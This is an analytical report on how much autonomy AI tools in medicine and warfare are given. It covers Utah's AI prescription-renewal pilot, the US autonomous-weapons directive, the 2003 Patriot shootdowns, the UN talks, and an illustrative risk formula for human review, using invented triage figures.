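The plan has no phase in the middle of either scale, where the software would announce a renewal and give a doctor time to object. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor, according to Healthesystems, but this works as a veto only if the pharmacist has some reason to doubt the renewal.

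Published accounts disagree about the thresholds for reviewing AI prescription renewals in Utah. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Healthesystems describes 250 patients in phase one, then 1,000 more in phase two with a later review of every decision. Fierce Healthcare reports that only a 10% sample would be reviewed in phase two. If a doctor reads every renewal the next day, the pharmacy may still be able to stop a bad one, but a 10% sample leaves the other 90% unreviewed.

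In the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 31% of the referrals overcautious. For every 100 requests, the software therefore recommended six or seven renewals that the first doctor would not yet have approved and referred about nine patients unnecessarily.

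Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97% of cases, either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information. This procedure can turn an objection into an approval but not the reverse, so 97% is an upper limit on agreement and 91% is the better number to use in a risk estimate.

Even the 91% figure measures agreement, not correctness. The doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor had no way to notice. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic's earlier claim of 99.2% agreement came from 500 urgent-care cases the company reviewed itself, so it is a poor guide to renewals.

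About three months in, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it had found possible vulnerabilities, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Officials refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection only for phase one, because the later phases are meant to remove the review. Seven months after it started, the pilot was still in phase one, so Utah had tested the software's advice but had no results yet from software acting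 alone.

### Grading by the consequence of error

Utah has since approved a tool with more autonomy but less potential for harm. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends a first prescription to a pharmacy. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and later reviews at least 10% once a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

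Nolla's software chooses the drug itself, whereas Doctronic's renews one that a doctor chose earlier. The case for allowing software to make that choice is that the likely harms are mild. The director of Utah's AI office called acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), and Nolla's chief executive named redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects.

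In *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) turn that reasoning into a four-tier scheme. Low-risk tasks, such as flagging a missing follow-up appointment, can run automatically as long as records are kept and clinicians can override them. Medium-risk tasks, such as suggesting an overdue kidney test, need a clinician's confirmation. Diagnosis and medication changes are high-risk and require a human in the loop. Critical events such as shock require a human in command and explicit emergency routes. Nobody has yet built the system this proposal describes.

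Grading by consequence and grading by autonomy can reverse the order of two functions in the same heart-failure tool:

| Function | Level of autonomy (OECD) | Tier by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a leaflet from an approved template and sends it without asking | High | Low |
| Recommends a higher dose of a heart drug, which the doctor must prescribe | None | High |

The dose adviser would be Level 2 in Shujaat's framework, with a relative risk of "low–moderate". Zhu and colleagues put it in the high tier because a doctor who accepts a wrong dose can injure the patient. Doctors should not raise the dose of one drug in their example without recent potassium and kidney results, and a tool that failed to notice these were missing would be dangerous at any level of autonomy.

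A level of autonomy describes how much authority a tool has, while a tier of consequence helps determine how much it should have. Regulators combine related ideas in the international categories for medical software, which are based on both how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in the decision.

The risk tier can also change while the autonomy level stays the same. Zhu and colleagues rate scheduling a follow-up visit as low-risk in general but higher-risk for a patient with falling blood pressure or worsening kidney results. The tier of the drone's casualty ranking could likewise change depending on how badly each soldier is hurt, while its action autonomy stayed at "none".

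## How armed forces classify autonomous weapons and decision support

Armed forces classify weapons mainly by who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines three kinds of weapon and lists what developers and commanders must do before using them. States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the American definitions are a useful reference for other countries too.

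### Three kinds of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. If it is operator-supervised, operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The operator is said to be "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised autonomous weapon, and "out of the loop" with other autonomous weapons.

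The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank doesn't. If an operator sends a missile against six tanks crossing a bridge, the operator has selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to destroy any tank of that model within ten kilometres, the missile selects the target, so it is autonomous, even though a person launched it and chose the type of target.

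A weapon's class depends on the tactics used with it as well as its hardware. Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch still count as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. The definition also depends on how the weapon is "intended" to work. Like the FDA's criterion about reviewing a recommendation, it describes the stated level of autonomy, and somebody has to check the level in use separately.

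None of the three definitions mentions AI, so a weapon that follows simple fixed rules can be autonomous. Blanchard and Bruun note that landmines are sometimes classed as autonomous weapons, although the American directive excludes them.

### What each kind requires

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean a person has to approve each attack, and the directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate".

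Other requirements are easier to check. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get input from the operator. Lawyers must review the weapon, and its safety features must follow the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E.

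Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The exemptions matter as much as the rule:

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | No, provided it has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Yes, except for certain defences against equipment such as incoming missiles |
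| Other autonomous | The weapon | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming |

The defences exempt from senior review protect staffed bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed uncrewed vehicles and ships. For bases and crewed vehicles and ships, the exemption covers defence against attacks that come too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle unaided. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

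An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Designers of medical tools could copy this rule. A hospital that approved stroke software for adults would then have to review the software's level of autonomy again before using it on children.

### Changes since 2023

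The January 2023 text may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. Whether the department has issued the update is unclear, so readers may want to check for a newer edition before applying the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for keeping the categories but tightening them, because people routinely confuse them.

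The American armed forces also revised their targeting doctrine in April but did not publish the revision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. If the action is an attack, the weapon would change from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised autonomous. If the action is an earlier step, such as redirecting an unarmed surveillance drone, the directive doesn't apply.

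A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future, so both can be accurate. The claim about selecting and striking targets also covers only AI, not older automatic weapons that follow fixed rules.

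### Where each enters the targeting cycle

Work on an attack usually begins long before anyone fires. Blanchard and Bruun condense several countries' doctrines into a four-phase targeting cycle, and autonomous weapons operate in only one phase.

| Phase | What it involves | Where decision support enters | Where an autonomous weapon enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Setting the aims of the targeting effort | Indirectly, for instance through war games | Nowhere |
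| 2. Target identification | Drawing up target lists and choosing the means of attack | Nominating and ranking targets, suggesting munitions, estimating harm to civilians | Nowhere |
| 3. Mission execution | Finding and attacking the targets | Tracking targets, comparing courses of action, showing which weapons are available | Identifies, selects and attacks |
| 4. Assessment | Judging what the attack achieved | Estimating damage, helping with reports | Nowhere |

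An autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made earlier. For example, people may choose a type of vehicle, and the weapon then selects the particular vehicle during the attack. A decision-support tool instead presents particular people or objects to a user, who then decides.

In phase 2, software can have the most influence over who is attacked. One method compares data on a person's habits with data on people already suspected of being fighters, and nominates the person if the two match. Suppose the software nominates a taxi driver because he often visits the same addresses as a group of fighters. In phase 3, a drone operator checks that the car on the screen is the taxi driver's. The check succeeds and the driver is killed, even though he is not a fighter, because the operator confirmed only that he was the man on the list and not whether he belonged there.

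The phases can also overlap and feed back into one another. If software in phase 4 wrongly reports that a destroyed building is still in use, planners may put it back on the target list.

### Tools that only nominate targets

Software that only nominates targets isn't an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't attack anything. If it runs on an analyst's computer, separate from any weapon, it normally isn't a semi-autonomous weapon either, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. But a weapon with the same software built in is covered, because the directive lists pointing out potential targets and prioritising selected ones among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. The rules on testing, training and displays then apply. Moving the software from the weapon to a separate computer can remove those requirements without making its errors less dangerous.

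Lawyers could dispute whether some software counts as part of a weapon system. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. Software that feeds coordinates straight to a launcher might qualify, but a list that an officer reads at headquarters probably wouldn't.

Such a list can still largely determine who is attacked. Suppose software searches the records of 10,000 people and nominates 100, and a commander approves 80 of them. The commander has selected the targets in the directive's sense, but all 80 came from the software's list. ATRACT's medic similarly chooses whom to treat from casualties that the software has found.

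The directive would not cover an American version of ATRACT, both because it is an unarmed platform and because it is not a weapon system. That exclusion is reasonable for a medical drone, but it would still apply if a command post used the positions of the people the drone found to aim artillery, which is the change of function that Lee and colleagues worry about. The directive regulates equipment that applies force and barely addresses where the information came from.

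*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the AI-enabled "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The weapon rules would then cover software that nominates targets. Such an approach would be hard to limit, because maps and weather forecasts also contribute to attacks. A narrower rule could cover only software that names or ranks particular people or objects to attack.

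Much of the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI is less binding than the directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors asked ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is too few to estimate how common these problems are. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which, as the director of the review pointed out, doesn't have the standing of a department instruction.

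### The Patriot's two modes

A system can easily move between the directive's categories. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, uses radar to track objects in the sky and software to classify them. By the directive's definitions, it is a semi-autonomous weapon in manual mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in auto-fire mode, although the radar, missiles and crew are the same in both.

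For the purpose of approval, the directive treats a weapon with both manual and autonomous modes as autonomous, whichever mode is in use, so a manufacturer can't avoid the senior review by pointing to the manual mode. A new system like the Patriot might still escape the review under the exemption for defending occupied bases against missiles. That exemption depends on what the operators intend to shoot at, but in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified as missiles.

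On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both men aboard. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed their battery was under attack. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

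The board found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, probably because of a power failure. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

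The second accident came on 2 April, when a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the original directive, reconstructs it in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the battery was in auto-fire mode and launched.

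Both accidents began with a false report of a missile. In the first, the system advised and people made the final decision, as they do with a decision-support tool. More time, a working link to headquarters or training on false alarms might have saved the Tornado. In the second, an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire, and the crew most needed to know which mode the system was in. The current directive addresses this by requiring displays that clearly show which actions the operators must take and which the system will take.

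The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a report summary published in 2005. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. Designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, in which people would be too slow, but in the war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Software that mistook one in 10,000 of those sorties for a missile would have raised about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles.

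The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also judged the defence against missiles a substantial success, so permanently switching off the automatic mode would have weakened that defence. The level of autonomy that suited a mass attack was too high when many friendly aircraft were flying. A record of the Patriot's level of autonomy would need at least two entries, one for each mode, each stating the conditions in which commanders may use that mode.

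### Three ways to regulate decision support

Reports about the tools Israel has used to choose targets in Gaza have made governments ask whether rules on autonomous weapons should extend to decision support. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options and think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of them. They expect the choice to depend on what states and institutions are willing to do.

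States could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Opaque software, poor battlefield data and failures in unfamiliar surroundings affect both technologies, and a system like the Patriot can belong to either class. Joint rules would also stop manufacturers from avoiding the rules on autonomous weapons by adding an "approve" button and calling the weapon decision support. But diplomats have already spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons alone, and some of the safeguards wouldn't transfer to decision support. For example, a limit on how long a weapon may search an area wouldn't help an officer who reads a list of names at headquarters.

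A separate process for decision support could concentrate on the officer who uses it. Decision support causes harm indirectly, through a person who accepts its output, so the rules could cover training, the time allowed for review and the evidence shown on the screen. Decision support is also used in more of the targeting cycle than autonomous weapons are, and it raises questions under human rights law as well as the law of war. However, a new process would take years to set up, and negotiators would have to decide which rules apply to a system that can operate either as an autonomous weapon or as decision support.

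The third option is to make no special rule. The law of war already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever software they use. Commanders remain responsible for their decisions. Armed forces have also used computerised decision support since the 1970s, and a rule written for today's software could soon be obsolete. But the general duty to take precautions doesn't specify how many minutes a commander should spend on a nominated target, or whether a name and a score are enough evidence to approve it.

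*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to the way all these debates refer to "AI" in general. It argues that policymakers should not try to regulate "AI" as such but should name the particular type of system and what people use it for. The word covers systems with very different uses and faults, so a criticism of one may not apply to another. Two of the paper's examples process intelligence. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radars, social media and other sources, while Clearview AI's software matches faces against a collection that the company puts at 10 billion images. A rule requiring a minimum accuracy for face recognition would make sense for Clearview AI's product but would miss most of what can go wrong with Palantir's.

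This is good advice for anyone writing a rule or a risk assessment, but naming the system isn't enough. A rule for "the Patriot" would still have to distinguish its two modes. Wood and colleagues accept that context usually matters more than the system in deciding whether a use is permissible, but they set context aside to keep their survey manageable. Blanchard and Bruun cover some of that context. They recommend examining the conditions in which a system works as a weapon or as an adviser, what its hardware and connections allow it to do, and who has to authorise each step. Those questions lead to rules for functions, which also suit a tool that changes class when a user switches its mode.

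### The UN talks

States negotiate on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks do not cover tools that only nominate targets, unless states decide to include decision support.

A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding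 Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" because states now have a mandate to draft an instrument and a binding text remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that a month earlier 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

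That majority can't adopt a binding protocol on its own in Geneva, because the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. Even if the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, a single government could block it.

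## Calculating how the level changes the chance of harm

Raising a tool's level of autonomy takes away a person's chance to correct its errors, but also their chance to overturn its correct outputs. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on which the person would do more often. A short formula compares the two and gives the probability used in a risk matrix.

### The formula

The formula needs four quantities:

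- e, the error rate: the share of cases in which the tool's output is wrong
- c, the catch rate: the share of wrong outputs that the person corrects
- o, the wrongful override rate: the share of right outputs that the person overturns
- h: the chance that a wrong decision does harm if nobody corrects it

A decision can go wrong in two ways. Either the tool is wrong and the person misses it, which happens in e(1 − c) of cases, or the tool is right and the person overturns it, which happens in (1 − e)o of cases. Adding the two and multiplying by h gives the risk per case:

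R = h × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o]

Without review nobody catches or overturns anything, so R = h × e. Review therefore lowers the risk only if it removes more errors than it adds, which is the case when

c > o(1 − e)/e

This break-even condition gets harder to meet as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It compares the person's and the machine's misses and false alarms, weighted by how serious each error is and how often failures occur. The formula above applies the same kind of calculation to a person who checks a machine.

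### An example with 1,000 urgent casualties

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose the drone grades 1,000 casualties who all need urgent treatment, so any wrong grade is too low. A quarter of the casualties with an uncorrected wrong grade come to harm (h = 25%). The last two columns show how many are harmed if the tool is wrong in 8% of cases and how many if it is wrong in 2%.

| What the tool does | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Harmed at 8% | Harmed at 2% |
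|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displays findings, and the medic picks the category | 70% | 3% | 12.9 | 8.9 |
| Recommends a category | 50% | 2% | 14.6 | 7.4 |
| Acts unless the medic vetoes | 15% | 0.5% | 18.2 | 5.5 |
| Acts without review | None | None | 20.0 | 5.0 |

A medic who works without the tool and errs in 10% of cases harms 25.

The first row at 8% can be checked from the 80 wrong grades and 920 right ones. The medic corrects 56 of the wrong grades and misses 24. He also overturns 27.6 of the right grades, which makes 51.6 wrong decisions in total, and a quarter of those is 12.9.

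The first two rows have the same OECD level, "no action autonomy", because nothing happens in either until the medic acts. Their risks differ because a medic who has seen a recommended category may examine the evidence less carefully. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives this assumption some support. In its study, people checked facts with an AI assistant on examples where the assistant's confidence was low. Showing them only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right, and did not lower it when the assistant was wrong. Showing them its judgement led to over-reliance. The exact catch rates in the table are guesses, though, and measured rates vary a good deal.

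### Why the order reverses

More review reduces harm when the tool's error rate is 8% but increases it when the rate is 2%. At 2%, the tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 grades, and the medic who sees only findings still catches 70% of them, or 14. He also overturns 29.4 of the 980 right grades, so his review adds about twice as many errors as it removes. Under the break-even condition, his review reduces errors only if his catch rate is above 34.5% at the 8% error rate, which it is, or above 147% at the 2% rate, which is impossible.

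With these catch and override rates, the first ordering holds when the error rate is above about 4.8% and is completely reversed when it is below about 3.2%. Between those rates, the ordering is partly reversed.

The reversal depends heavily on the override rates. If the medic who sees findings overturned 1% of correct grades instead of 3%, four casualties per 1,000 would be harmed at the lower error rate, fewer than with no review. So when a tool is very accurate, it makes sense to find out why people overrule it before taking away that power.

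Experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

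In two of their examples, the AI alone was 73% accurate. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so their involvement made the AI's result worse. People classifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, so their involvement improved it. Whether human review reduces errors therefore depends on the tool's error rate, the catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that people correct) and the override rate (the share of its correct answers that people wrongly change). At a 27% error rate, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than about 2.7 times the override rate, and the people judging hotel reviews fell below that ratio.

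Doctors can also undervalue a good tool. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) traces the harm from adding an AI tool to how people use information. Extra evidence can't make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse, since she can always ignore it. Real people combine the evidence badly, and the tool leaves them worse off when the resulting errors outweigh the value of the new information. In the paper's model, if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, AI alone eventually makes better decisions than people using AI. This result concerns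 the quality of decisions and doesn't settle whether anyone should hand a life-or-death decision to software.

The example also assumes the catch rate stays fixed as the tool improves, which is doubtful. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the harm from a missed error. As the tool improves, this reviewer spends less time checking, and the share of cases with an undetected error stays the same until the tool is good enough that the reviewer stops checking. If medics behave like this, the gain from a lower error rate will be smaller than the table shows.

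### When the two mistakes do different harm

Among urgent casualties, a missed error and a wrongful override have the same effect, because in both cases someone who needs help moves down the list. In a mixed group, their effects can differ. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* distinguishes ranking people too low, which delays care for the sickest, from ranking too many people too high, which can overwhelm hospitals. Both kinds of error cost lives, but one may do so more often than the other.

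The remedy is to use two chances of harm, h₁ for the tool's uncorrected errors and h₂ for wrongful overrides:

R = h₁e(1 − c) + h₂(1 − e)o

Suppose a medic in a mixed group mostly overrules the tool by moving people up, and that this harms somebody in only 5% of cases. If findings are displayed and the tool is wrong 2% of the time, three people per 1,000 would be harmed with review and five without it, so the reversal would disappear.

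In targeting the difference is even greater. Let e be the share of civilians among the people the software nominates. A commander who wrongly rejects a fighter doesn't attack a civilian, so h₂ is close to zero if we count only harm to civilians from the attack. Review then protects civilians if it catches any of the software's errors, however accurate the software is. The argument for removing the reviewer from a very accurate triage tool therefore doesn't carry over to a target list. The fighter may go on to kill people, and a commander has to weigh that too, but it belongs in a separate calculation where everyone can see the trade-off.

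### Delay

The formula does not account for harm caused by the time that review takes. Ahmad and colleagues warn that even a short delay in assessing a casualty can affect the order of treatment and the chance of survival.

The simplest correction adds the harm from waiting to R. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each minute of waiting harms another five of the 1,000 urgent casualties. Studying the displayed findings takes the medic two minutes, judging a recommendation takes half a minute, and the veto window lasts 20 seconds. At an error rate of 8%, the totals become:

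| What the tool does | Harmed by wrong decisions | Harmed by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays findings | 12.9 | 10.0 | 22.9 |
| Recommends a category | 14.6 | 2.5 | 17.1 |
| Acts unless vetoed | 18.2 | 1.7 | 19.8 |
| Acts without review | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |

The arrangement with the fewest wrong decisions is now the worst of the four. Recommending a category is the best, although that could change if the medic were slower or the injuries could wait.

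Queues make the delay worse. If a medic reviews four casualties one after another before anyone gets treatment, the last waits for all four reviews. Triage without a tool is also slow. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* cites a mean of 147 seconds per patient in the response to the 2016 attack in Nice. At that pace, four casualties would take nearly all of the ten minutes that ATRACT's designers have in mind. A fair comparison has to count triage time for the unaided medic too.

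### Errors that the person and the tool share

The error rates of a tool and a medic can be multiplied to find how often both are wrong only if the two make their mistakes independently. If the tool is wrong in 8% of cases and the medic in 10%, both would then be wrong in 0.8%, which would mean two people harmed per 1,000. But the tool and the medic often work from the same data, so their mistakes may not be independent.

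Suppose half of the drone's wrong grades come from mixed-up chest straps, and the medic catches none of these errors. His overall catch rate falls from 70% to 35%, and 19.9 casualties come to harm instead of 12.9. That is about as many as with no review, even though the medic is as careful as before. Doctors who reviewed prescription renewals in Utah faced a similar limit, since they saw only what the software had asked the patient.

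Shared evidence can also mislead someone when the tool is working properly. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a person who treats the AI's opinion as new evidence although it partly rests on facts she has already considered, so she counts those facts twice. In an example calculated with their formula, a medic alone is right 90% of the time, and a tool based on half as much evidence is right about 82% of the time. If none of the tool's evidence overlaps with the medic's, the two together are right about 94% of the time. If nine tenths of it overlaps and the medic counts it twice, they are right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than the medic alone.

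In that model, trusting the AI too little can partly offset the double counting, so more trust isn't always better. But too little trust can also waste a good tool. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models. This help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and the stronger language model would have done better alone.

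How much a reviewer reduces the chance of harm depends partly on where the reviewer's evidence comes from. A medic who can look at the casualty has evidence that a faulty chest strap can't affect. An officer at a command post who sees only the same readings as the software has no such evidence, and adding a second officer with the same screen helps little.

Several outputs from one tool can also share an error. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses rules from medical experts to fill gaps in a robot's observations. If the robot's cameras detect an amputated leg, the software raises the probability of severe bleeding. If the cameras are wrong about the leg, the medic may see two findings that seem to support each other but come from the same mistake.

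### More cases

R is the risk per case, so total harm is R multiplied by the number of cases. If a tool halves the risk per case but people use it to handle five times as many cases, total harm rises by a factor of 2.5. In a hypothetical targeting example, suppose the share of civilians among the people attacked falls from 10% to 5%, while the number of people attacked rises from 100 to 500. The number of civilians attacked then rises from 10 to 25, even though the error rate has halved.

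The tests by Rusiecki and colleagues give a real example of the same arithmetic. They entered their system in a DARPA triage competition where robots assessed 20 simulated casualties, a mix of volunteers and manikins. Each casualty had nine findings to report, such as severe bleeding, breathing trouble and alertness, for a total of 180.

| | Robot alone | With the expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 55 | 171 |
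| Right | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong | 30 | 75 |
| Not reported | 125 | 9 |

The share of reported findings that were correct rose from about 46% to 56%, but the number of wrong ones still increased 2.5-fold.

Whether handling more cases justifies making more mistakes depends on what would have happened to the extra cases otherwise. The casualties were in the field whether or not the robot assessed them, and 116 more findings may justify 45 more mistakes if a medic would otherwise know nothing. However, a medic who sees a blank knows to look for himself, while one who sees a wrong "no severe bleeding" may go elsewhere. In targeting, the extra cases can be people whom nobody would have attacked without the software. For triage, the total should therefore cover everyone who needs help, including people the tool never reaches. For targeting, it should cover everyone attacked, because a lower risk per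 strike does not prove that fewer civilians die.

### How realistic is an 8% error rate?

Measured error rates vary too much by task for any of them to simply replace the 8%. *Autonomous Systems in Triage* (Lyons, 2022) divided hospital triage into six stages because researchers were working on different parts of it.

The baseline is how accurately people sort casualties without AI. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* describes a British field test in which ambulance, police and fire crews sorted simulated casualties using a quick paper-and-tag method. They put 80.3% of casualties in the right category, 13.1% in one that was too high and 6.2% in one that was too low. The 6.2% is a share of all 259 casualties, including those who could not have been ranked any lower, so it is not directly comparable with the 10% assumed for the unaided medic. If half of the casualties were urgent and all the low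 rankings fell in that half, the rate among urgent casualties would be about 12%.

*Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* gives a figure with a more suitable denominator, the patients who need a major trauma centre. A widely used American scheme for ambulance crews identifies only 65% to 85% of them, so it misses 15% to 35%. Choosing a hospital isn't the same as choosing whom to treat first, but the 10% miss rate assumed for the medic seems low.

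For AI tools, 8% looks even more generous. In the DARPA competition, the system with expert rules was wrong on severe bleeding in 7 of 19 attempts. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models from 2025 on the written notes of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki. The highest raw agreement with the doctors' five-level urgency score was 61.7%. The models tended to rank patients as more urgent than the doctors had, so much of the disagreement would not have delayed anyone's care. The study also treated the doctors' score as correct, so if a doctor was wrong, a model that gave the right score was marked wrong.

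The 8% falls within the range in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review that found AI tools ranked between 2% and 17.2% of cases too low. The figures probably vary partly because the studies defined errors differently. The study with the lowest figure counted only errors that could do harm.

Given this uncertainty, it helps to calculate how high the tool's error rate could be before the medic would do better without it. With the invented rates above and no allowance for delay, the tool improves on the unaided medic up to an error rate of about 26% if it displays findings, 17% if it recommends a category, 11% if it acts unless vetoed, and 10% if it acts alone. The lower levels of autonomy therefore leave much more room for error in estimating the tool's accuracy.

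Showing that a tool is good enough for the higher levels takes many cases. Lijo uses the standard statistical rule that if a tool makes no errors in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 2% therefore takes about 150 urgent casualties, all graded correctly. If ATRACT's test set really was seven clips, even a perfect score would have ruled out only error rates above about 35%.

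## How well people catch a tool's errors

In the invented triage example, the medic's catch rate fell from 70% to 15% as the drone did more of the work. In studies of what happens when a tool that people rely on breaks down or gives bad advice, some catch rates were near the bottom of that range.

### When the automation breaks down

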